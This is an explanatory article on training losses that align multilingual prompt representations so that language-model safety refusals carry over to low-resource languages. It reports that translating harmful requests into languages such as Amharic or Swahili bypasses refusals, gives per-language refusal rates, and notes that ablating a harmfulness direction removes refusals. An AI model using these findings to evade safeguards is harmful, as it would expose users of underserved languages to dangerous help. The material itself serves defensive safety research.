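# Aligning representations and outputs across translated prompts to make model safety consistent between languages

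## Why refusals weaken in translation, and what a loss on parallel prompts is

Parallel-prompt alignment is a family of training methods meant to make a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, respond to a request the same way in any language. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but mostly in English and a few other languages with plenty of text. The refusals often fail to carry over, so a model that declines a request in English may answer it in Swahili. To reduce this gap, researchers give the model parallel prompts (the same request in two or more languages) and add a term to the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The term measures how much the model's internal vectors or output probabilities differ between the versions, so training makes them more similar. Most published tests date from 2025 and 2026 and use open models with roughly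 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

### The refusal gap

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, measured refusals in 23 languages. They gave three open models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in every language. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a rough proxy for how much text in each language a model was trained on. The ten high-resource languages, including English, German, Chinese and Japanese, each make up more than 1% of the archive. The seven medium-resource languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, each make up between 0.1% and 1%, and the six low-resource languages each make up less than 0.1%.

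On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Qwen's refusal rate fell the most, from 85.6% in high-resource languages to 28.8% in low-resource ones. Llama's fell from 83.5% to 32.5%, and Gemma's only from 94.5% to 70.3%. Refusal rates also varied a good deal among the low-resource languages.

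| Language | Qwen2.5-7B: harmful / harmless prompts refused (%) | Gemma-2-9B: harmful / harmless (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: harmful / harmless (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.9 / 9.0 | 86.2 / 1.0 | 38.6 / 0.8 |
| Amharic | 4.4 / 5.4 | 72.7 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 7.0 |
| Burmese | 29.5 / 8.4 | 54.9 / 3.8 | 40.2 / 8.0 |
| Khmer | 31.1 / 7.0 | 74.3 / 5.4 | 44.8 / 5.2 |
| Sinhala | 41.4 / 11.6 | 67.0 / 5.8 | 40.9 / 4.8 |
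| Yoruba | 43.5 / 39.8 | 66.6 / 30.4 | 20.8 / 9.8 |

Qwen looks safest in Yoruba by the first number in each cell, but the second number shows that it refuses harmless Yoruba prompts almost as often as harmful ones, so its refusals there have little to do with harm. In Amharic it refuses almost nothing of either kind. GPT-4o-mini judged which responses were refusals and agreed with human labels on 92.5% of a 600-example sample. It mistook other responses for refusals more often than it missed real ones, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

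Other researchers count harmful answers instead of refusals. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful answer, so lower is safer. The safety rate is the share of responses that a judge scores as safe. Neither can be calculated from the refusal rate alone, because a model can respond safely without refusing, for instance by steering the user elsewhere or giving an irrelevant answer. Irrelevant answers are common in low-resource languages. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) gave translated harmful prompts to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and found that 18% to 35% of its replies in nine low-resource languages were irrelevant to the request. Among the relevant replies, 25% to 38% were harmful, depending on the language, compared with 0% to 2% in nine high-resource languages.

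Leading laboratories now publish multilingual safety figures, but not for the languages where the gap is widest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, reports a harmless response rate of 94.67% for the model alone and 99.53% in the company's chat product, which includes standing safety instructions in every conversation. This rate is the share of harmful prompts to which the response did not facilitate the harm. Both figures pool Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. On Aziz and colleagues' scale, four of these are high-resource and three are medium-resource. *Section 8*, an online summary of the safety results for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports 97.84%, with minimal differences across the seven languages tested. The gap therefore seems small in a leading commercial model for languages with a fair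 amount of text, but there is no comparable public number from these evaluations for Swahili or Yoruba.

### Prompts as vectors

Two translations of a prompt can be compared inside a model through their hidden states. The model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, with each layer mixing in information from other tokens. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector at that layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats.

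An English sentence and its Swahili translation rarely have the same number of tokens, so their hidden states cannot be paired one to one. Researchers therefore reduce each prompt to a single vector, a step called pooling. Mean pooling averages the hidden states of all the tokens at the chosen layer. Last-token pooling keeps only the hidden state of the final token. In a generative model, a token's hidden state can depend only on that token and those before it, so only the final token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt. The answer also starts from that token.

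The usual measure of how alike two such vectors are is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. It doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 although the second is twice as long. The squared distance between them is 25. A loss based on cosine similarity would not change this pair, while a loss based on distance would move the two vectors closer together.

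Directions in this space can carry meaning, and the one that matters most for refusals is the harmfulness direction. To find it, Aziz and colleagues take the last-token hidden states of a set of harmful prompts at one layer and average them into a vector a, do the same with an equal number of harmless prompts to get b, and compute

v = (a − b) / ‖a − b‖

The resulting vector v has length 1 and points from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one. The dot product of v with a new prompt's hidden state is that prompt's harmfulness score. This direction also plays a causal role in refusal. When the researchers computed it from the ten high-resource languages and removed it from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B at a middle layer, refusal of harmful prompts in those languages fell to nearly zero. Low-resource prompts still separate into harmful and harmless along this direction, but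 the harmful ones score lower than their high-resource counterparts, which may explain part of the gap in refusals.

### What ordinary safety training does

Most of the safety training in this literature uses two standard methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with example answers, raising the probability of those answers. Its loss is the negative log-probability of each answer given its prompt, summed over the data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a preferred and a rejected answer to each prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model.

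The obvious way to use either method for Swahili is to translate the training data into Swahili. Shen and colleagues tried this with five high-resource and five low-resource languages, using the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training. Before training, 77.4% of the model's responses were harmful in the high-resource group and 80.4% in the low-resource group. SFT on translated safe answers reduced these rates to 57.4% and 70.6%, so the gap grew from three points to thirteen even though the training data covered both groups. Reinforcement learning against a multilingual model of human preferences helped the low-resource group even less, leaving its rate at 78.0%. Shen and colleagues blame the scarcity of low-resource text in pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from raw text. If they are right, adding more translated answers would have the same limitation.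 That is a reason, apart from cost, to look for a training signal that acts on what the model computes from a prompt.

### The general form of the loss

Parallel-prompt methods get that signal from the translations themselves. Nearly all of them fit one formula:

total loss = ordinary training loss + λ × disagreement between translations

The ordinary loss may be SFT, DPO or plain next-token prediction. The researcher chooses the weight λ. At zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training, and the larger λ is, the more training favors agreement between translations over the ordinary loss. In one training step with, say, English and Swahili, the program runs both versions of a prompt through the model, pools the hidden states at the chosen layer into one vector for each language, and computes the disagreement between the vectors, for example as one minus their cosine similarity. It then adjusts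 the model's parameters slightly to lower the total loss.

A model can reduce the disagreement term to zero by mapping every prompt to the same vector, but it then cannot distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The objective therefore needs something else to keep different prompts apart. The ordinary loss partly does this, since a model cannot give good answers if it represents all prompts identically. Some methods also add a term that pushes apart the representations of unrelated sentences, or a penalty for deviating from the original model.

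The formula also allows different choices for what the disagreement term compares: whole hidden states, only the part of the hidden state that bears on harm, or the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs. Comparing hidden states also requires choosing a layer. Results depend heavily on that choice because layers near the input and output deal more with the words of a particular language than the middle layers do.

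The choice of training text also matters. Translated harmful prompts target refusal directly. Benign parallel text, meaning translated sentences with no harmful requests among them, is far easier to collect, for instance from encyclopedias or language courses, but a method that trains on it relies on refusal carrying over with the general alignment.

If a model refuses a prompt in English but complies in Swahili, training the two versions to agree could remove the English refusal instead of adding a Swahili one. Many methods therefore make English the anchor language, whose safe behaviour the other languages are meant to copy. In practice, the training program treats the English vector as a constant and computes adjustments only through the other languages. English can still drift a little because all languages share the same parameters, unless the fixed vectors come from a frozen copy of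 the model. The alternative is to let every language change and rely on ordinary safety training, run at the same time, to preserve the refusals.

All these variants reduce the number of answers a developer needs. For 1,000 harmful prompts in ten languages including English, SFT on every language needs 10,000 safe answers, and DPO needs 20,000 answers, because each prompt takes a preferred and a rejected one. With a parallel-prompt loss, the developer needs answers only in English (1,000 for SFT or 2,000 for DPO) and 9,000 translated prompts, which are usually much shorter than answers. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) highlight that the multilingual consistency loss of Bu and colleagues (2026) requires no supervision of responses in the target languages.

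The prompts still need translating, and the same review describes translated safety datasets that lose the harmful intent of the original. If a prompt is mistranslated, the loss trains the model to treat two different requests as the same. Parallel prompts can also at best extend the anchor language's idea of harm to other languages. A prompt set translated from English does not contain harms specific to other places, such as the toxic local products that one model presented as safe to users writing in Hausa.

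### From encoders to generative models

Training a model to give translations similar vectors is an older idea than safety training for chatbots. Multilingual BERT, a Google model, is an encoder, which turns a sentence into vectors that a separate layer, trained for one task, uses to predict a label or an answer. Google trained it on Wikipedia text in over 100 languages with no translated pairs, while XLM, from Lample and Conneau (2019), added a training objective on parallel sentences. Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, showed that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors even without training on translations, provided the languages share layers. In their eight-layer models of two languages, removing all shared vocabulary lowered accuracy on a test of logical inference by 1.1 points, and giving each language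 its own first six layers lowered it by 22.6. Cao and colleagues (2020) then aligned multilingual BERT directly on parallel sentences, and Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2021), in *Investigating Post-pretraining Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Question Answering*, applied the method to answering questions from passages in another language. Their loss adds up the squared distances between the vectors of words that translate each other, plus a penalty for moving any vector away from its value in the original model. The gains from alignment were small and uneven. For English questions about passages in four other languages, multilingual BERT's average score at finding the right passage rose from 60.8 to 62.1, while that of XLM-R, another encoder, fell from 63.0 to 61.0. Later work has applied alignment to generative models and their safety.

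The layer that predicts a label from an encoder's vectors can usually do so without any information about which language the sentence was in. But a generative model uses the same layers to process a Swahili prompt and produce a Swahili answer, so a loss that erases the difference between Swahili and English hidden states may also erase the information that makes the model answer in Swahili.

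## Contrastive alignment of middle-layer hidden states

Training with a contrastive alignment loss can bring the hidden states of translations closer together without making them identical. The loss is low when a sentence's vector is much closer to its translation's vector than to the vectors of other sentences, so the English and Swahili versions of a prompt can still differ, for instance in whatever part of the hidden state encodes the language.

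Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, added a contrastive alignment loss to the fine-tuning of two generative models, the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their problem resembles the refusal gap in that a developer has training examples for a task in a few languages and wants the skill to carry over to others. But they did not measure safety behaviour. Their tasks were picking details out of voice commands, translating, and listing the names in a text, and they aligned the models on ordinary translated sentences.

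The first experiment was a retrieval test. For a sentence in one language, a program searches 997 candidate sentences in another language for the one with the most similar mean-pooled vector. Retrieval accuracy is the share of sentences for which it finds the true translation. Across 35 languages, the average was below 50% for both models, and low-resource languages reached less than half of that average. A model fine-tuned on five other languages did the voice-command task best in languages with high retrieval accuracy at the middle layer. This correlation could simply reflect how much text the model had seen in each language, since models perform better in French than in Javanese on almost any measure. Ordinary fine-tuning couldn't test whether better alignment improves the task, because it left retrieval accuracy on Llama almost unchanged, at 39.4% compared with 39.1% before. Adding an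 alignment loss makes that test possible because it directly raises the similarity between translations.

### How a training step works

The alignment data are pairs such as an English sentence and its Welsh translation. In an alignment step, the training program does the following:

1. It takes a batch of 32 pairs and runs each sentence through the model separately.
2. It reads the hidden states at the middle layer, which is the 16th of 32 in Llama and gave better overall results than a layer near the bottom or the top. It mean-pools them into one vector per sentence.
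3. It computes the cosine similarity between a sentence and its translation, and between that sentence and the other sentences in the batch.
4. It turns these similarities into a loss and adjusts the trainable parameters to lower it.

For a sentence s with translation t, the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(cos(h_s, h_t) / τ) / Σ_v exp(cos(h_s, h_v) / τ) ]

Here h_s is the pooled vector of s, and v runs over the true translation and the other candidates in the batch. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking t as the translation of s. The temperature τ sets how sharply this probability responds to differences in similarity.

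The next step uses a batch of task examples and the ordinary task loss, and training alternates between the two kinds of step. Each pair of steps serves the same purpose as the weighted sum in the general formula, but without a weight λ to choose. Alternating doubles the computation compared with task training alone. Both kinds of step update only an adapter, a set of small matrices added to the model's layers. In Llama, the adapter has about 21 million parameters, and the original 8 billion stay fixed.

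Liu and Niehues also tried making English a fixed anchor, but dropped this because it brought no consistent gain. Their method therefore lets English representations change during training, which is harmless for their tasks but could weaken English refusals in safety training.

### A worked example

Suppose an English sentence has a similarity of 0.6 to its Swahili translation and 0.4 to one other Swahili sentence. At a temperature of 1, the translation's share is e^0.6 / (e^0.6 + e^0.4) ≈ 0.550, and the loss is −log 0.550 ≈ 0.598. At a temperature of 0.1, the exponents become 6 and 4, the share rises to 0.881 and the loss falls to 0.127. If training then moves the similarities to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss at this temperature falls to about 0.0003.

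| Similarity to translation / to other sentence | Loss at τ = 1 | Loss at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.598 | 0.127 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.371 | 0.0003 |
| 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The contrastive loss depends only on the gap between a sentence's similarity to its translation and its similarity to a non-translation. A sentence with similarities of 0.3 and 0.1 has the same loss as one with 0.6 and 0.4, although its vector is much further from its translation's vector.

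A low temperature also concentrates training on sentences that the model still confuses, rather than those it already separates well. With similarities of 0.6 and 0.4, moving the sentence 0.01 closer to its translation lowers the loss by about 0.0045 at a temperature of 1 and by about 0.012 at 0.1. With similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, the same move lowers the loss by about 0.003 at a temperature of 1 and by almost nothing at 0.1. Liu and Niehues tried four temperatures and chose 0.1 for Llama and 1.5 for Qwen, based on the loss on held-out translation data.

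### Why the other sentences matter

The other sentences in the batch serve as negatives. They help prevent collapse, in which the model takes the shortcut of giving every sentence the same vector. The last row of the table shows the contrastive loss for a collapsed model. Every candidate has a similarity of 1, so the true translation gets the same probability as every other candidate. The loss is log 2 ≈ 0.693 with two candidates and log 32 ≈ 3.47 with 32, the same as for random guessing.

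In safety training, two different requests for help with a weapon would count as negatives of each other, so the loss would push their hidden states apart even though the model should refuse both. This might weaken refusals, but Liu and Niehues had no reason to test whether it does.

Some methods leave out the negatives and rely on the ordinary loss to keep sentences distinct. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) compares a contrastive loss with a squared-distance loss without negatives, applying each to matching chunks of parallel documents in small English–Arabic models with 360 million parameters. The baseline scored 0.9% on the paper's measure of cross-lingual sharing. With chunks of 4 or 20 words, the contrastive version scored 2.2% to 2.3% and the version without negatives scored 1.7% to 1.9%. With chunks of 100 or 250 words, the contrastive version stayed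 at 2.2% or higher, while the version without negatives fell to between 0.3% and 0.5%. The contrastive loss was clearly more robust to chunk length, though these results don't prove that the vectors collapsed without negatives.

The weight on the alignment loss may also need more careful tuning when there are no negatives. In *Soft Token Alignment for Cross-Lingual Reasoning*, He, Park and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a plain cosine loss on averages of the tokens it predicts. The model solved 74.0% of a set of school mathematics problems in seven languages before any training, 78.3% after training with a weight of 0.5, and 69.3% with a weight of 1. They suggest that too much alignment overwhelms the ordinary loss.

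### Gains in the aligned languages

The main test was slot filling, extracting details from a command to a voice assistant and giving each one of 60 possible labels. For example, the model should extract a time and a date from a request to be woken at five in the morning this week. Liu and Niehues fine-tuned the models on this task in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish and tested them on 15 other languages, the transfer languages. They used the alignment loss for the five transfer languages in which an earlier model had done worst, pairing Welsh, Javanese, Japanese, Swahili and Tagalog sentences with English ones. The F1 score combines the share of extracted details that are correct with the share of correct details that the model finds, and a perfect score is 100.

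| | Llama 3 8B: task training only → with alignment | Qwen 2.5 7B: task training only → with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| F1, five languages with task training | 76.6 → 77.0 | 76.3 → 77.0 |
| F1, all 15 transfer languages | 60.2 → 61.7 | 53.5 → 55.3 |
| F1, the five aligned transfer languages | 51.7 → 55.5 | 41.6 → 46.5 |
| Retrieval accuracy, all 20 languages (%) | 39.4 → 73.2 | 20.9 → 20.5 |

Most of the improvement is in the aligned languages, especially those that started low. On Llama, Javanese rose from 41.0 to 48.2, Welsh from 44.0 to 49.4 and Swahili from 42.8 to 47.7. Japanese and Tagalog started at about 65 and gained less than a point each. The pattern is the same on Qwen, where Welsh rose from 27.0 to 36.5 and Swahili from 23.5 to 30.4.

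The ten transfer languages outside the alignment data gained much less, about 0.5 points on average on Llama and 0.3 on Qwen. On Llama, Greek and Icelandic each rose by 3.0 points, but five of the ten got slightly worse. Turkish rose by 1.8 points on Llama and fell by 1.8 on Qwen. Liu and Niehues take the average gain as a sign that alignment improves transfer in general, but the evidence is weak because differences of this size could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

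The retrieval results are harder to explain. On Llama, alignment nearly doubled retrieval accuracy, yet F1 in the transfer languages rose by only 1.5 points. On Qwen, F1 rose by slightly more although retrieval accuracy did not improve. Liu and Niehues suggest that Qwen started from too low a level, with accuracies of 0% in many low-resource languages. Qwen's higher temperature might seem another possible cause, but in the translation experiments, alignment at that temperature raised its retrieval accuracy from 38.8% to 75.6%. (Both figures are probably too high, because some of the test sentences were also in the training data.)

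Retrieval accuracy is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed. *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which studies encoders, cites earlier work in which contrastive alignment gave inconsistent gains once researchers controlled for model size and random variation. A developer therefore can't infer from well-matched hidden states that a model will refuse harmful requests in Swahili, and has to test it in Swahili and count the refusals.

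### How much parallel text it takes

The method needs little data. The alignment set had 264 sentence pairs for Javanese, 371 for Swahili and 823 for Welsh, the three languages that gained most on Llama. The pairs came from Tatoeba, a collection of short sentences for language learners.

The choice of languages matters more than the amount of text. When Liu and Niehues aligned Greek, Hindi, Thai and Turkish with English instead, those four gained 1.1 points on average, and the 15 transfer languages together reached 61.4, almost the same as in the main experiment. When they aligned Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Spanish, which already had task training, those languages gained 0.7 points and the transfer languages reached 60.4, compared with 60.2 for task training alone. Aligning more high-resource languages would probably be wasted effort for a developer who wants better behaviour in low-resource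 ones.

Similarity between hidden states generalizes much more easily than task performance. When Liu and Niehues trained Llama on the alignment loss alone, using only German–English pairs, retrieval accuracy across the 20 slot-filling languages rose from 39.1% to 71.9%. Spanish–English or Chinese–English pairs did about as well, and a mix of five languages reached 80.2%. The subject matter of the training sentences had a modest effect. Accuracy was 77.7% with German–English pairs from the same source as the test sentences and 68.5% with pairs from transcripts of public talks. But these figures measure only retrieval, and the Qwen results show that retrieval and task performance do not always change together.

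### Adding alignment to a finished model

Developers may want to align a model they have already fine-tuned, perhaps without access to the original training data. To test whether this is possible, Liu and Niehues trained two adapters for Llama separately, one on the task and one on alignment, and averaged their parameters. The best average gave the task adapter a weight of 0.9. On slot filling, the merged model scored 61.3 in the transfer languages, compared with 61.7 for joint training and 60.2 for task training alone.

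Merging also worked for translation. When translating from English into three languages without task training, the merged model scored 80.2 on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality, compared with 80.7 for joint training and 79.6 without alignment. On the language pairs with task training, it scored 82.0, compared with 81.5 for joint training. Training the alignment adapter takes only a few hundred sentences per language. In principle, a developer could merge one into a model that already refuses harmful requests in English, but these experiments don't show whether the refusals would survive or spread to other languages.

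### Where it helped less or did harm

Gains were smaller for languages in non-Latin scripts. Greek, Hindi, Japanese, Thai and Urdu improved by an average of 0.5 points on slot filling. Liu and Niehues attribute this to tokenization, which often splits text in these scripts into fragments that don't match meaningful units, so an average over the tokens may capture the sentence's meaning poorly.

Their per-language results suggest a simpler explanation, which is that only one of these five languages, Japanese, was in the alignment data. Four of the five aligned languages use the Latin alphabet. Among the ten languages without alignment data, the gain averaged across the two models was about 0.4 points for both Latin and non-Latin scripts. Japanese did gain little for an aligned language, but so did Tagalog, which uses the Latin alphabet and started from a similar score on Llama. The script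 may still matter, but this experiment can't separate its effect from those of the starting score and the choice of alignment languages. This matters for safety because several languages with large refusal gaps, including Amharic, Burmese and Khmer, have their own scripts.

The alignment loss improved Llama's translation and had mixed effects on Qwen's. Qwen's average COMET score on the language pairs in its task training fell from 78.4 to 77.6, mostly because its score for translation into Icelandic fell from 52.0 to 46.5. Liu and Niehues suspect a mismatch between the English-centred alignment data and Qwen's original training, which was less centred on English.

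The hardest task used longer texts, averaging more than 150 tokens in English. Llama had to follow a worked example and return the people, places and organizations in a passage as JSON. Alignment raised F1 from 82.1 to 83.1 in the two aligned languages, Danish and Swedish, and from 79.3 to 79.8 across all five transfer languages. In the three languages with task training, it lowered F1 from 83.4 to 82.4, mainly because Chinese fell by 2.2. Liu and Niehues suggest that applying the alignment loss to single short sentences may interfere with the processing of longer inputs. If so, tests of refusal after this kind of alignment should include long prompts as well as one-line requests.

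### Later tests

Other researchers now use the method as a baseline, calling it MidAlign. For example, *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) examines how it harms culturally specific answers. Another study, by He and colleagues, applied it to Qwen3 models while fine-tuning them on reasoning problems in seven languages. Compared with fine-tuning alone, it raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 45.7% to 46.3% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 68.7% to 69.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

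Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026) got worse results in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*. They trained base models in English and four other high-resource languages, then tested factual recall in Greek, Hebrew, Korean and Vietnamese. Average accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning was 54.3% on Llama 3.1 8B and 51.6% on Qwen3-4B, compared with 47.0% and 40.9% with contrastive alignment. Accuracy varied widely between the four test languages, so the exact size of the drop means little. But this experiment and the high-resource test by Liu and Niehues both suggest that aligning high-resource languages does little for other languages and may do harm.

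Yamamoto and colleagues think that whole-sentence averages are too coarse a target and that pulling entire hidden states together can destroy information about the language. Their method, CAROT, works on single tokens. It splits each token's hidden state into a part that identifies the language and a remainder. It then matches the tokens of a sentence with those of its English translation using optimal transport, which pairs two sets of points so that the total distance between them is smallest. Training moves only the remainder towards the matching English tokens, and tokens without a clear match stay where they are. CAROT gave the best accuracy in 11 of 18 comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning and contrastive alignment. On factual recall in the four untrained languages, it reached 56.1% on Llama but only 45.0% on Qwen, which was below ordinary fine-tuning.

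### Changing what the loss compares

Some variants keep the contrastive loss and also protect the output language. *AlignX* (Mengyu Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the Bu of the multilingual consistency loss) applies a contrastive loss at a middle layer and a second loss at the last layer. For the second loss, a small classifier takes the final vectors of two sentences and predicts whether the sentences are in the same language. Training the model along with the classifier keeps languages easy to tell apart near the output.

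They tested the parts separately on LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model, by having it translate between five European languages. With the contrastive loss but no language classifier, 12.6% of the translations were in the wrong language. This fell to 4.9% with only the classifier and 4.2% with both. The contrastive loss therefore didn't increase wrong-language output when the classifier was there to preserve the output language. How much it does so alone is less clear, because the comparison lacks a model trained the same way without either loss.

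Bandarkar, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers*, compare router weights instead of hidden states. Their method is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The router gives the chosen experts weights that add up to 1. Averaged over a sentence, these weights show how much each expert contributed. The loss penalizes the difference between the averages for an English sentence and its translation, with the English side held fixed. Bandarkar and colleagues argue that these averages are more meaningful than averages of hidden states, in which features of different tokens can cancel out.

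This router loss uses no negative examples. Mixture-of-experts models normally train with another loss that spreads the work across experts, and Bandarkar and colleagues expect that second loss to prevent collapse. They did not test this in long training runs. In short runs on four models and seven languages, the router loss beat further training on text alone in 13 of 14 combinations of model and language and tied in the other. The average gain was 0.9 points on general benchmarks. Hidden states also became more similar to their English counterparts, although the router loss did not act on them directly.

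For one of the models, Marco-Nano, they also tried a cosine loss on mean-pooled hidden states. In Sinhala, the average score was 26.1 without alignment, 26.3 with the hidden-state loss and 26.8 with the router loss. In Hungarian, the scores were 37.4, 36.9 and 38.1. The router loss gave the highest score in both languages, but the hidden-state loss had no negatives either, so this result is little evidence about the contrastive loss of Liu and Niehues.

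## Putting all translations of a prompt on one line: the multilingual consistency loss

*Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a multilingual consistency (MLC) loss that compares all the translations of a prompt together, whereas the contrastive loss compares them two at a time. The MLC loss is low when the vectors for a request in English, Swahili, Chinese and other languages lie along one line. Bu, Liu and colleagues add it to ordinary safety training on English answers so that the English refusals spread to the other languages. Unlike Liu and Niehues, they measured safety directly, and they report very large gains.

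### From ten translations to one matrix

For each prompt in a batch, the training program does the following:

1. It runs the prompt and its translations through the model and takes the hidden state of the last prompt token in each language. By default it uses the final layer, although other layers give a different balance of safety and general ability.
2. It multiplies each hidden state by a matrix W and adds a vector b. This linear projection gives a shorter vector, and W and b train along with the model.
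3. It divides each projected vector by its length, so that every vector has length 1.
4. It places the vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Z, with one column per language.
5. It computes the singular values of Z, which measure how far the columns spread in different directions, and turns them into a loss.

The total loss follows the general formula for parallel-prompt methods:

total loss = DPO loss on English answers + λ × MLC loss

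The DPO term uses only the English prompt, a safe English answer and an unsafe English answer. The other languages enter only through the MLC term, so this training includes no refusals written in Swahili.

### Why one large singular value means one line

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns. If Z has rank 1, every column is a multiple of the same vector, so the columns are collinear, meaning they all lie on one line through the origin. Conversely, nonzero collinear vectors form a matrix of rank 1.

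Rank is a poor training target because it changes in jumps. Ten vectors that are almost parallel can still form a matrix of rank 10. Singular values change gradually, so they can measure how close the columns are to lying on one line. If we project each column onto the line through the origin that fits the columns best, the squared lengths of the projections add up to σ₁², the square of the first singular value. The remaining singular values, σ₂, σ₃ and so on, measure the spread in directions perpendicular to that line.

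Since each of the m columns has length 1, the squares of the singular values always add up to m:

σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₘ² = m

The sum of the squared distances from the columns to the best line is therefore m − σ₁². By the Eckart–Young theorem, no matrix of rank 1 is closer to Z than the one formed by projecting Z's columns onto this line. The sum is zero only when σ₁ equals √m and the other singular values are zero, which is when the vectors are collinear.

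The MLC loss rewards a first singular value that is much larger than the rest:

MLC loss = −log [ exp(σ₁ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ / τ) ]

The program averages this over the prompts in the batch. The formula looks like the contrastive loss, but it compares the singular values for a single prompt and involves no other prompts. When the vectors have length 1, σ₁ can never exceed √m, and raising it automatically lowers the other singular values. Bu and colleagues therefore don't need the fraction for the reason they give, which is that maximizing σ₁ alone would have no upper limit. The fraction instead changes the strength of the loss's gradient once the vectors are fairly close.

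### A worked example

Suppose three languages give the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The best line runs along the second vector, and the squared distances to it are 0.36, 0 and 0.64, which add up to 1. The third singular value is 0 because all three vectors lie in a plane, so σ₂² is 1. The squares of the singular values add up to 3, so σ₁² is 2. The singular values are therefore 1.414, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 0.2, the first singular value's share is e^7.07 / (e^7.07 + e^5 + e^0) ≈ 0.887, and the loss is about 0.12.

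The table compares this with three other sets of vectors and with a plain cosine loss, which is one minus the cosine similarity averaged over the three pairs.

| Vectors | Singular values | MLC loss at τ = 0.2 | Cosine loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6), (0, 1) | 1.414, 1, 0 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| (0.96, 0.28), (0.8, 0.6), (0.6, 0.8) | 1.673, 0.448, 0 | 0.0024 | 0.10 |
| Three identical vectors | 1.732, 0, 0 | 0.00035 | 0 |
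| Two identical vectors and their opposite | 1.732, 0, 0 | 0.00035 | 1.33 |

The MLC loss almost vanishes well before the vectors are identical, and it does so even sooner with ten languages. If every pair of the ten has a cosine similarity of 0.5, the MLC loss is only about 0.0025, while the cosine loss is 0.5. This fits the view of Bu and colleagues that their loss is a softer constraint than a cosine loss, which damaged general ability more in their tests. Raising the temperature to 0.5 increases the MLC loss for the same vectors to about 0.29, so a higher temperature pushes the languages together harder.

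This loss moves the English vector too, rather than holding it fixed as a target for the other languages. If (1, 0) in the example were the English vector, training would pull it towards (0.8, 0.6) just as it pulls the others. Only the DPO term keeps the English answers safe.

### What the loss leaves free

The last row of the table shows that a Swahili vector pointing exactly away from the English one would get the same MLC loss as a perfect match, because the two are collinear, although their cosine similarity is −1. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) introduced this use of singular values in *Principled Multimodal Representation Learning* to match videos, sounds and captions. They assume that two vectors for the same item never have a negative similarity, which rules out opposites. Bu and colleagues use the loss without stating that assumption. The omission probably matters little in practice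 because translations of a prompt rarely start out with opposite vectors.

A more serious weakness is that the MLC loss is computed on one prompt at a time, so it has no negative examples to prevent collapse. Liu and colleagues add a term that pushes apart the best-fit lines of different items. Removing it lowered their model's accuracy at finding the right video for a caption by 0.4 to 2.4 points on four test sets, but the model did not collapse.

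In the safety version, only the DPO term discourages collapse, and its training data do little to train the model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Bu and colleagues kept only prompts with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one, so every training prompt had received at least one unsafe answer.

The projection allows another shortcut, which is to make b much longer than the vectors it is added to. All the projected vectors then point roughly along b, and the loss is close to zero without any change to the model. Training evidently did more than this, since the model's answers changed a lot and a version without the projection was about as safe.

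### Training data and baselines

The training prompts come from PKU-SafeRLHF, an English collection of prompts with pairs of answers labelled for safety. GPT-4o translated the prompts into Chinese, Russian, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish, and Bu and colleagues discarded failed or poor translations. This left 2,835 prompts for training and 180 for testing, each in ten languages including English. Training updated all of the model's parameters.

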